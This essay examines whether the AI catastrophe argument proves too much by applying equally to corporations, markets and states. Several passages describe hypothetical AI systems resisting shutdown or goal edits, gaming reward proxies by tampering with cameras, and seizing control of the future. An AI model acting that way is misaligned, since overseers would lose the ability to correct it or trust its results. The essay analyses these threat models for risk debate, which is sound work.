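# Corporations, markets and bureaucracies as powerful optimizers that have not destroyed humanity

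## The AI catastrophe argument and what it means to prove too much

The AI catastrophe argument, which comes from AI safety research, is that advanced artificial intelligence will probably lead to an existential catastrophe unless people get much better at controlling what it pursues. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, have all voiced this worry. The argument concerns systems more capable than people, up to superintelligent ones, which would be far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

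An argument proves too much if its reasoning would equally establish something known to be false. One objection to the AI catastrophe argument is that it proves too much because it also applies to firms, states and markets. Firms and states pursue aims that differ from those of the people around them, markets push production toward results that nobody chose, and all of them can do things that no single person can. If the argument is good, it seems to imply that they would destroy humanity too, yet humanity has lived alongside them for centuries.

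### The argument in three steps

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote out a compact version in order to look for its holes ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In outline:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed.
2. Their goals will probably be bad, about as bad by human lights as an empty universe.
3. Such systems will therefore take the future out of human hands.

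A system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whatever its inner design. The main reason to expect goal-directed AI is commercial. A customer can give such a system an objective and get a result, whereas a system without goals needs a person to work out what to ask of it at each step. Grace lists two further reasons. Training may produce goal-directed systems unintentionally, and a system with inconsistent preferences may have reason to make them consistent, which would make it more single-minded over time.

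AI systems may end up with bad goals because nobody can write down exactly what people want, so developers reward a stand-in for it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critique of the argument, collects the usual examples. One simulated agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. In a hypothetical case from Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors to speed up the drug trials. Greater intelligence would not obviously prevent such failures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system can be very good at reaching its goals whatever those goals are.

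A system is misaligned if it pursues outcomes that differ from what the people affected want. Thorstad points out that even a system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, though nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad also put Russell's cancer case to the language model GPT-4o, which refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can identify what people want, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do with the means to act. It still counts against the picture of a machine that follows orders with absurd literalness.

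Control of the future could pass to AI quickly or slowly. In the quick version, a system designs decisive new technology, or repeatedly improves itself until nobody can stop it. In the slow version, AI systems accumulate money and influence because they are better than people at acquiring them, and people's share shrinks. Both versions depend on a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a system could overpower humanity.

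Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides similar reasoning into six premises about the years up to 2070. Some of these are only implicit in Grace's outline: that powerful goal-pursuing systems will become possible and affordable to build, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe.

### Why so many goals are said to favor resources and survival

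The bad-goals step depends mostly on a claim about instrumental goals, which are goals that serve some further goal. Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, argued that certain instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they help with almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the standard examples. A machine cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so staying on helps with that goal and nearly every other. A system that maximizes paperclips will end up with fewer of them if someone edits its goal, so it has reason to prevent the edit. Resources and information also help with almost any goal.

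The argument holds that goals can conflict even when they look perfectly compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people will compete for energy. A system whose goal has nothing to do with people could compete with them in the same way, and it could also come into conflict with them because they might switch it off.

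Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the point about survival into a theorem in 2021. Thorstad explains it with a small example. An agent can enter one of two rooms or switch itself off. Each room contains several states that the agent can move among, but the agent can't leave the off state. Every state has a number for how much the agent values it. An agent that values being off at 3, and nothing else above 2, will switch itself off. If the numbers are shuffled among the states, the 3 usually ends up in one of the rooms, and the agent then usually has reason to go there instead. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one option leaves open a copy of all the futures that another does, then at least as many shufflings favor the first as favor the second.

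Thorstad has three complaints about this. First, the theorem is about staying switched on, which does not come close to showing that agents will try to disempower humanity. Second, an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if those values were shuffled. Third, the result is suspiciously easy to reverse. If the off state is replaced with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent can only count sheep, the same theorem implies that most shufflings send the agent there to count sheep forever. Either the danger has a trivial fix, or counting the available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

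Tarsney is more sympathetic to the general idea. The method is to pick an agent's goals at random, with every outcome equally likely to be the one it values most, and ask which option the agent will choose. If one option leaves open every outcome that another does and more, the agent is at least as likely to choose it. But in many choices, neither option includes all the outcomes of the other. An agent content with almost any outcome mainly needs the power to block a few terrible ones, while an agent content with almost none needs the power to bring about the few it likes, so no single scale of power ranks the options correctly for both. Tarsney finds that the prediction of power-seeking is strongest when an agent can gain absolute or near-absolute power, since that suits nearly every goal. The same tendency may predict rather little in a world of many rival powers, where seeking more power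 is risky and takes a lot of resources.

An agent may also not pursue something that would be useful to it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other things matter too. The catastrophe argument needs systems that pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments show this. Thorstad seems right about what has been proved. Tarsney's result suggests how the argument might be strengthened, since a system gives up less by seeking total power the nearer it is to the capability threshold.

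### Why a near miss is said to be as bad as a wide one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the catastrophe argument, holds that it is not enough for developers to get a system's goals roughly right, because human value is fragile. If a list of what people care about left out only their dislike of boredom, the best future by that list might be a single perfect moment, repeated without end. A weak system with such a goal would be a nuisance, but one strong enough to remake the world would remake it to fit the list and devote no resources to anything missing from it.

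Grace doubts this. Deleting a whole component of value is a drastic change, and people make this kind of mistake when they write their values down from memory. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose is badly wrong, but image generators trained on many photographs of faces do not leave off the noses. A system that learns values from many examples might likewise get close enough to human values, perhaps within the range of differences that already exist among humans.

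Defenders of the argument reply that trained systems may make a different sort of error. Suppose people reward a system for results that look good to them. In ordinary cases, results that look good are good, so the system's goal seems nearly perfect. But a system that can tamper with the cameras can get full marks however badly things actually go. A goal that was almost right everywhere else is then completely wrong in the one kind of case that a powerful system is likely to bring about. This is a better reason for alarm than the missing item on the list, but it shows only that such errors are possible, not how often training would produce them.

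### The argument without utility functions

Writers on the subject often frame this in terms of utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome. A utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected number. Grace observes that the reasoning about resources applies well to such a maximizer but less well to other systems. Exact maximization is computationally intractable, so no physical system does it. Systems instead fall along something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, far along it, a device that builds a mining empire to pay for research into keeping a room at 68 degrees. A household robot might work entirely by reflex ("if in the hallway, move north") and keep the house tidy for years without looking for a new way to do it.

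The argument does not require the AI to be a maximizer. An optimizer here is anything that reliably pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high by some measure, whether or not it has a mind. How it must work depends on how hard the outcome is to reach. Reflexes may be enough to keep a house tidy, but not to prevent all disease. Humanity has not managed that, so anything that does must find methods nobody has yet used. On this version of the argument, powerful optimization is dangerous however the optimizer works inside, because many of the methods open to a very capable optimizer involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. The weak point is how many of the methods are harmful. Nobody has counted them, and the claim that most are harmful is still an intuition.

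The restatement makes the argument more robust. It also allows a comparison with institutions, because almost nothing in the argument is now specific to software. An organization is a firm, state body or other group that acts through coordinated members, and many organizations reliably achieve objectives that no individual could. A market is not an organization, since its participants do not act as a unit, but it can still be an optimizer. Grace rewrote the three steps with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and this version is the usual way to argue that the original proves too much.

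### Gaunilo's island

Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives an everyday example of an argument that proves too much. Someone says you cannot be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you cannot disbelieve in Bigfoot either.

The classic example is Anselm of Canterbury's argument in the *Proslogion* of 1078. Anselm tried to prove God's existence from the idea of God alone, defined as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* sets out the steps. Even a person who denies that God exists understands this definition, so the being it describes exists at least in that person's understanding. But it is greater to exist in reality than in the understanding alone. If the being existed only in the understanding, one could conceive of something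 greater, the same being existing in reality. That contradicts the definition, so the being must exist in reality.

In *In Behalf of the Fool*, Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, argued against Anselm by describing a lost island, richer and more excellent than every other land. Gaunilo then offered a proof that the island exists. Anyone can understand the description, so the island exists in the understanding. It is more excellent to exist in reality as well, so the island must be real, since otherwise any real country would be more excellent than it. Gaunilo remarked that if someone offered this proof in earnest, it would be hard to say who was the greater fool, the person offering it or the person accepting it. Anselm addressed the island in his rejoinder.

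Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, shows that Anselm's proof of God and Gaunilo's proof of a perfect island match line for line. If the parallel is sound, Anselm's proof must go wrong somewhere. The island example doesn't show where, which makes this kind of objection both quick and unsatisfying. A defender of Anselm has to find a difference between the cases that undermines the island proof but not Anselm's.

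Anselm replied that his reasoning applied only to that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and he promised to give the lost island to anyone who could apply it to something else. This asserts a difference but does little to explain it. Alvin Plantinga, a twentieth-century philosopher, gave a better answer. A few more palm trees would improve any island, so "greatest conceivable island" has no meaning, whereas knowledge has a maximum, which is knowing everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that enough palm trees would eventually crowd an island and spoil it. The critic can also switch from islands to the highest conceivable score on a test that has a top mark. A defender of the catastrophe argument runs the same risk, because a difference between AI and corporations may not hold between AI and states or markets.

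### What a defender can reply

Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* distinguishes three things a critic might mean by saying that an argument proves too much. The argument may have a false premise, since a parallel argument of the same form leads to a falsehood. Its premises may be true but its form invalid. Or it may be inconclusive, because similar reasons support something implausible and so are weak evidence. The last reading best suits the AI catastrophe argument, because its steps contain the word "probably" and the survival of one civilization does not refute a claim about probability. If the corporate version is a close parallel, it should lower confidence in the AI argument by an amount that depends on how close the parallel is.

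The defender might accept the unwelcome conclusion. Nobody would do this for the island, but the corporate version's conclusion is about the future, and a person can believe that firms and states are slowly taking control of the future from humans.

A reply that concedes less is to show that a premise fails in the parallel case but holds in the original, as Plantinga tried to do with the palm trees. For corporations, one could try to show that they do not pursue goals in the relevant sense, or that their goals are close enough to what people want. The argument about AI would then stand without revision.

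The remaining option is to add a premise that distinguishes AI systems from corporations. One might say that corporations consist of people, are too slow, or fall short of the capability threshold. The three steps mention none of this, and Grace argues that if such a fact explains why corporations have not destroyed the world, the original argument has to refer to it. Even the reply that corporations are not smart enough, which seems simply to deny that they could take control, has to specify a threshold. The outline applies to systems more capable than the most capable human, and a large firm arguably meets that standard already. With the extra premise, the argument no longer covers powerful goal-directed things in general, and its defenders need some evidence that AI systems will lack whatever has held corporations back.

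## The same argument with corporations in place of AI

Grace made the corporate version by copying out the case about AI and changing the noun. The result runs roughly as follows:

1. Any given corporation will probably be goal-directed.
2. If people build superhuman, goal-directed corporations, the outcomes these want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe.
3. If most goal-directed corporations have bad goals, they will take the future out of human hands.

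Under each step, Grace repeats the reasons for the AI version, noting only that a couple of pieces don't carry over and don't seem essential. On a stricter count, five of the eight reasons carry over more or less intact, two carry over in part, and one fails.

### Which reasons carry over

The commercial reason for expecting goal-directed AI applies at least as well to corporations, because investors and customers want an organization that can achieve a given objective without instructions at every step. The point about consistency also applies, since a firm that sells equipment at a low price from one division and buys the same equipment at a high price for another has an obvious reason to make its preferences consistent.

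The claim that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems by accident doesn't apply to corporations, since nobody trains them that way. Competition could have a similar effect, though. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that corporations are subject to Darwinian selection, which naturally gives them a drive to survive. A robot is a designed artifact and may have no such drive. This step of the argument is arguably stronger for corporations than for AI.

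Two of the three reasons for expecting bad goals apply to corporations almost unchanged. Nobody knows how to write human welfare into a corporate charter. Money and survival are useful to a firm whatever it makes, and a firm that pursued most of what people value could still violate the rest. It is also easy to find a goal that is useful for a while and disastrous later. Grace's AI example was a system with the sole objective of maximizing a company's revenue, which would make the company money until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in openly harmful ways. Grace's corporate version uses the same example without the AI.

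The other reason is that developers can't reliably give a system any specific goal, even a good one. This is partly true of corporations, because founders can't reliably fix what their company will pursue either. Kuipers mentions a 2010 Delaware ruling against the founders of Craigslist, who had tried to protect the company's culture at the expense of its value to a shareholder, eBay. The part that doesn't apply to companies is a theory about machine learning, that training tends to leave systems with unintended goals, which could be almost anything. Companies usually drift toward making money, which people have had centuries to get used to. Grace may be too quick to call the missing part inessential, since a defender of the argument could say that unpredictable goals are what would make AI worse.

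The slow route to taking control suits corporations well, because they accumulate money and influence. Kuipers notes that they have no fixed lifespan, so they can earn compound interest for longer than any person can. The quick route suits them less well. A corporation might develop a decisive technology, but it can't redesign its employees' brains, so it is hard to see how one could improve itself repeatedly until nobody could stop it. This step of the argument still holds for corporations, though, because it needs only one of the two routes.

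### What a reply has to include

Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but few people think those problems threaten humanity's existence. Defenders of the original argument who explain this by a difference between corporations and AI must add that difference as a premise about AI and support it.

If corporations are safe because they are too incoherent to pursue one aim to the end, the AI argument needs an added premise that AI systems will be more coherent. Grace gives some reasons to doubt this premise. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If very single-minded AI systems tend to cause damage, customers will have a similar reason not to buy them. The added premise keeps the argument from applying equally to corporations, but it makes the argument's first step harder to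 establish.

One reader of the essay thought the demand unfair because Grace wrote the outline and left out points that people worried about AI had long discussed, such as how closely and quickly AI systems might coordinate compared with a firm's employees. This is a fair complaint about the outline, but people often do present the danger in this short form, as something more capable than us with different goals, and the corporate version undermines the short form. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later list from AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, states the demand more mildly. It says that the argument appears to apply to corporations as well, so someone needs to explain why they are not an existential risk.

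In a discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said no explanation was needed, because some corporations obviously could pose an existential risk if left unchecked. But "if left unchecked" implies that something is checking them, which is the start of an explanation. Another commenter asked what that something was and whether it would be unavailable for AI.

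### A tolerable outcome

For each gap in the catastrophe argument, Grace describes what the future might look like if the gap matters. For this gap, it looks something like the present. Large, powerful systems do things far beyond any individual's ability, and people have only a vague idea of the systems' goals. Those goals don't match human goals, but they overlap enough that many people are broadly in favor of the systems existing. The systems seek power and cause problems, which people and organized groups keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

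Elsewhere in the essay, Grace imagines AI systems trying to maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. In this scenario, everyone buys incredible amounts from Amazon and people wonder whether it is too much, but killing all the humans never looks like the best way to gain market share. Incentives might restrain an AI system even if its goals are bad, just as particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. Grace adds that incentives can probably restrain a narrower range of goals in more capable creatures. This concession is significant because it means life with corporations could be tolerable and still be a poor guide to life with something much more capable.

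Corporations may also be the wrong institution to look at. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the largest risks should come from the most powerful organizations, and that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. In a comment under the piece, its author imagines a sister Earth with no organizations larger than a family, whose inhabitants ask whether forming bigger ones would be dangerous. Telling them only about corporations would be a mistake.

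Because the catastrophe argument is about probability, a critic has to consider the whole record of institutions, not just the most reassuring one. The reply concludes that the record of governments might either support or undermine the argument.

### Corporations as artificial creatures

Other writers had compared corporations with artificial intelligence before Grace, mostly to make a different point. Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that corporations literally are intelligent agents. A leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A corporation has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in its members' minds and skills. It draws conclusions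 through set business processes, or by having other members check one person's decision against the corporation's goals before anyone acts on it.

A tiny company is hardly a separate agent from the person who created it. Kuipers argues that a large one can be, because Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple were the same agent. Kuipers accepts that the firing was a political fight among managers, but says that a corporation makes decisions through such fights, much as a brain settles on one response through neurons exciting and inhibiting other neurons.

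Kuipers thought the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots was very small, and worried about corporations instead. In the essay's dystopian scenario, humans face subjugation but, like chickens and dairy cows, not extinction. This is closer to the conclusion of the corporate version than it may sound, because permanent subjugation would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Kuipers did not think this outcome inevitable. The law allows a company to consider its employees, its customers and the environment if it can justify this by long-term shareholder value, and societies usually use social pressure to enforce duties that the law does not.

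Two science fiction writers made this comparison in December 2017. One of them, Chiang (2017), begins *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is supposed to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that such a system could solve problems no human could, yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Chiang calls the ability to do this insight, and describes corporations as machines that completely lack it. Chiang argues that the people in charge of a corporation presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and pushes them to let the market decide what is good. On this view, an organization with humans in it won't necessarily use human judgment.

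Chiang attributes the fear of AI to technology billionaires, who expect a superintelligent machine to stop at nothing because that is how they built their own companies. He also finds it ironic that people hope to make AI friendly when society did nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good. He later generalized the point in an interview, saying that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, according to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

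In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross said that artificial intelligence arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844 in the form of corporations, which he called "very old, very slow" AIs. In 1844, a British law let people register a company for a fee. Before then, creating one took a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

Stross distinguishes a company's overt goal, such as making cars or beer, from the implicit goal all companies share, bringing in revenue. A company that fails to do this goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing their overt goal, but sometimes they try to change their environment so that revenue comes in regardless, as when car makers lobby for laws that favor cars. Stross argues that the car industry by itself is not a pure maximizer, but that it starts to look like one when combined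 with oil, road building and insurance, and that together these industries kill about 1.25 million people a year. Companies can also replace anyone who works for them, including the chief executive, and they keep workers only as long as no software does the job more efficiently.

Stross does not expect self-improving AI, and regards belief in it as a religion in disguise. In the talk, he uses the history of companies as a guide to what today's software will do to people. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) discussed Stross and Chiang together and summarized their view that business leaders are projecting fears of their own companies onto computers.

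Kuipers, Chiang and Stross all doubted that runaway AI was coming and thought corporations were already a serious problem. Grace, by contrast, treats corporations as a problem that people can manage, and concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but that nobody has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely.

### Three incompatible conclusions

People who think corporations resemble misaligned superintelligences disagree about what follows, often along political lines. Some conclude that corporations are the real danger and that society should control them much more tightly or get rid of them. Others say that corporations have helped make people vastly richer over the past couple of centuries, with fairly minor side effects, so there is little reason to fear a misaligned superintelligence. A third group thinks that people have learned to keep corporations useful without letting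 them kill everyone, and that AI developers could learn from how they did it.

These conclusions can't all be right, and the resemblance doesn't help to choose between them. At most, it shows that corporations and AI are about equally dangerous, without showing how dangerous that is. People who use the comparison to condemn corporations must already assume that a misaligned superintelligence would be terrible, and those who use it to dismiss the danger from AI must already assume that corporations are fine.

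Chiang's essay uses the horror of the strawberry scenario to criticize technology companies while treating the scenario itself as a fantasy. These positions are consistent, because a story can be a good caricature of a company and a bad forecast. But the comparison with companies gives no reason to reject the forecast.

Of the three conclusions, the hope of learning from corporations requires the most work, because someone would have to find out what has restrained them and whether it would also restrain AI. It is also the closest to what Grace asks for.

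### Arguing from resemblance

Alexander answered Chiang in January 2018 in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts the comparison up to a point. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a future superintelligence would be another non-human optimizer. The people at Facebook know that its users enjoy meaningful offline relationships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could likewise understand human values and not care about them.

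Alexander rejects the idea that AI can be dismissed because it resembles corporations. By the same reasoning, someone could notice that fusion power plants would resemble stars, declare that stars are the real fusion power plants, and conclude that the future will never contain fusion power. Stars and fusion power plants do share a mechanism, but if anything, that is a reason to think fusion power is possible.

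Alexander also rejected the diagnosis of projection. The worry about AI came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky before technology billionaires took it up. Even if the billionaires had started it, he argued, their motives would not determine whether it was justified. Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, but the awful things that go on in Hollywood are not evidence about the climate.

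Some of Alexander's commenters thought Slate Star Codex had missed Chiang's point, which was about capitalism. One pointed out that the essay could count against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. They are right about the essay's main purpose. But Chiang also explained away the fear of AI as technologists' failure to see moderation as a virtue, and the example of the stars is a good answer to that.

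It doesn't work against Grace. Suppose an engineer argued that anything powered by fusion burns up whatever is around it, so a fusion plant would destroy the nearest city. It would be reasonable to reply that the Sun runs on fusion and Earth is still here. This would not show that fusion plants are safe. It would show that the engineer needs a better argument, presumably one that mentions distance. (The Sun may well swallow Earth in several billion years, which is more or less the position of those who think that corporations are winning slowly.)

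Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out Yudkowsky's objections. It lists ways a superintelligence could differ from a corporation, including its speed and its ability to copy and improve itself. If those differences matter to the question, arguing from corporations to superintelligences commits the noncentral fallacy of treating an unusual member of a category as typical. Concluding that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations also mistakes a precedent for proof of harmlessness, since learning to live with bonfires doesn't show that supernovas are safe. Yudkowsky also calls it derailing to say that corporations are the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable.

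The charge of derailing fits Chiang fairly well. It also fits Kuipers, who dismissed the danger from robots in one sentence. Grace makes neither of the claims that Yudkowsky objects to: that AI is no more dangerous than corporations, or that corporations are what people should really worry about. A defender who cites Yudkowsky's list of differences, or who answers that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, is doing what Grace asked for. The debate can then turn to whether the added premises are true and whether they explain why humanity has survived corporations.

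Grace's argument does require corporations to satisfy the premises in the same sense that AI systems would, and Grace complains in the same essay that "goal-directed" doesn't always mean the same thing. Many corporations are goal-directed in the weak sense that they fairly reliably achieve something, but they may well not be utility maximizers, which is the stronger sense. A defender of the AI argument could therefore reject the corporate version by insisting on the stronger sense. But the commercial reason for expecting goal-directed AI mostly supports the weak sense. Customers want their objectives achieved, and a system no more single-minded than a company could do that, at least until they ask for something that no company can do.

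## What firms, markets and bureaucracies optimize

The corporate version of the argument begins with the claim that a corporation will probably be goal-directed. The standard model in economics goes much further and treats a firm as maximizing profit. In this model, the firm knows its costs and the demand for its products, and it expands each activity until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. Few managers would describe their work this way. Defenders of the model mostly concede that, but argue that competition leads to the same result whatever managers think they are doing.

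### Whether competition selects for profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road, and an economist who knew where the gas was could have predicted this without knowing anything about the drivers. Unprofitable firms likewise run out of money, and the survivors look as if they had planned well.

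A firm's survival is weaker evidence that it maximizes profit than people tend to think. A firm survives by making some profit, and Alchian insisted that this is a weaker condition than making the most profit possible. Similarly, somebody wins a race even if all the runners are taking it easy. Lasting a long time doesn't prove much either, because it can happen by luck. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when whoever won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. A company that has lasted a century could also have been lucky, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started.

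Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that in a truly competitive industry, only firms close to the optimum would earn enough to stay in business. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that natural selection among firms helps to validate the assumption that they maximize profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews later attempts to prove that competition selects for profit maximizers. It does in a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, where prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology. Firms that maximize profit have the most to reinvest, so they come to dominate. But in a real economy prices respond to what firms do, so how profitable a way of doing business is depends on which other firms are in the market. Blume and Easley showed that under these conditions inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

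Their review also describes work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms with random profits, whose owners decide how much money to take out and how much to leave in. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its payments to owners never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses can always bankrupt it. Different policies give a firm the best chance of lasting, so the firms that remain after a long period of competition should be ones that behave as if survival mattered more than profit. This fits Kuipers's claim that selection gives corporations a drive to survive, which is one of the instrumental goals that supposedly make AI dangerous.

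### Good enough profits

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for work on how organizations make decisions, thought economists should observe those decisions directly. His prize lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the program's aims and didn't seem to be competing for control, but they argued constantly over how to divide spending between upkeep and play supervision. According to the textbooks Simon had studied, they should have compared what another dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because nobody had a measure of what a playground produces. The public works head saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while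 the recreation head saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance.

Simon called this subgoal identification. When people can't connect an organization's overall goal to anything they might do, they judge their decisions by smaller goals they can observe. Simon and his colleague Dearborn found the same thing among executives who had read a case study of one company. Sales and accounting executives mostly thought the company had a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization.

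Simon proposed that decision makers satisfice, meaning that they form an idea of how good an option needs to be, search until they find one that good, and take it. Their standards rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. A firm run this way aims for a satisfactory profit, which is also all a firm needs to survive in Alchian's account.

Economists still disagree about whether satisficing differs from maximizing. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) complained that the term had misled people, and that Simon had described maximizing by someone who must spend time and money to get information and think it through. Simon answered that a manager who wanted to stop searching at exactly the best moment would have to estimate whether further search was worth the time and money, in a situation already too complicated to work out. Evidence from markets doesn't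 settle the matter. People usually buy less of something when its price rises, as the maximizing model predicts, but Gary Becker showed that they would also do so under many irrational decision rules, because their money doesn't go as far.

The distinction matters to the catastrophe argument because a satisficer stops looking once it has found an acceptable plan. If a company wants a 10% return and has a decent way to get it, it won't discover the ruthless plan that would yield 12%. This is only moderately reassuring, because standards rise with success and an owner can set a target that only a ruthless plan could meet. Simon also attributed satisficing to the limits of what people can compute, and he expected business practice to change as computers improved. By 1978, formal methods for deciding when to reorder stock had apparently cut American firms' inventories significantly.

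### Managers and owners

Even a firm with a clear goal has to get its employees to pursue it. Jensen and Meckling defined an agency relationship as a contract in which one person engages another to do something that involves making decisions on their behalf. Shareholders and managers have this kind of relationship. A manager who owns an entire company and spends $100,000 of its money on a nicer office would bear the whole cost. After selling 80% of the shares to outsiders, the same manager would bear only $20,000 of the cost and so have more reason to spend the money.

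Shareholders can pay for monitoring, and managers can pay to guarantee their own good conduct, but some loss usually remains. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of this spending and the remaining loss "agency costs". They found these costs in all cooperative work, including work in government bureaus and universities and the writing of their own article.

Jensen and Meckling also concluded that a firm is not an individual. The law treats a firm as a single person, but they considered this a fiction that serves to connect many contracts among employees, investors, suppliers and customers. A firm's behavior results from these people's conflicting aims reaching a balance, much as a price does in a market. People don't usually think of the wheat market as having intentions, and Jensen and Meckling thought it a mistake to think of firms that way.

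For the corporate version of the argument, a company is goal-directed if it reliably brings something about, even if it has no intentions. A balance among many people can do that. Car companies, for example, produce cars year after year despite office politics. Agency costs do show that a company's objective is rarely the one in its annual report. It is closer to a mixture of profit, staying in business and the comfort of the people in charge.

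### When a board votes

Some philosophers think organizations are agents. List (2021) says that corporations, courts and states can function as intentional, goal-directed agents, and discusses them alongside artificial intelligence. This view draws heavily on a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose a board of three directors is considering a new factory. They all agree that the company should build it if, and only if, demand is sufficient and the financing is safe. They vote as follows:

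| | Is demand sufficient? | Is the financing safe? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board as a whole has decided that demand is sufficient, that the financing is safe, that together these justify building the factory, and that it won't build the factory. An employee who had to act on the minutes wouldn't know what to do.

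Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining judgments on connected questions like these can meet four modest-looking demands at once. The procedure must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give every member equal influence, settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A real board therefore has to give up at least one of these. It could vote only on demand and financing and let the decision follow, in which case it builds a factory that two of the three directors oppose. Or it could vote only on the factory and leave its reasons unsettled.

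List and Pettit's work supports the idea of group agency because, to stay consistent, a group sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members reject. Counting the members' views on a question therefore does not always reveal the group's view. The group has something like a mind of its own, though only in the sense that its positions must fit together and its members must act on them.

Opponents point out that directors can foresee how their votes will affect the outcome. Suppose the board votes separately on whether demand is sufficient and whether financing is safe, and builds the factory only if both pass. Director B thinks the financing is unsafe and wants to stop the factory, so B votes "no" on demand too. This creates a majority against demand, and the company doesn't build. The minutes now record a belief that demand is insufficient, although two of the three directors believe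 the opposite. The board's official beliefs would be a poor guide to its next decision, and B's preferences would be a better one.

Both sides seem partly right. A board can adopt procedures that make it act consistently enough to pursue a plan for years, which is all that the weak sense of goal-directedness requires. But its members can still redirect it, so its goal is less fixed than that of the hypothetical paperclip maximizer.

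### What a market maximizes

A market's goal, if it has one, is harder to identify than a firm's because a market has no board whose minutes might state it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices coordinate people as a planner would, by conveying information that no planner could collect. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers around the world use less of it. Millions of people adjust to the closure, though hardly any of them know about it or need to.

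Hayek's point explains how a market coordinates people, but not whether the result is good. By the first welfare theorem, the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto efficient under certain conditions, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Everyone must take prices as given, so there can be no monopolies. People must know what they are buying and always want more of something. There must be a market for everything people care about, which rules out pollution and other harms that prices don't reflect.

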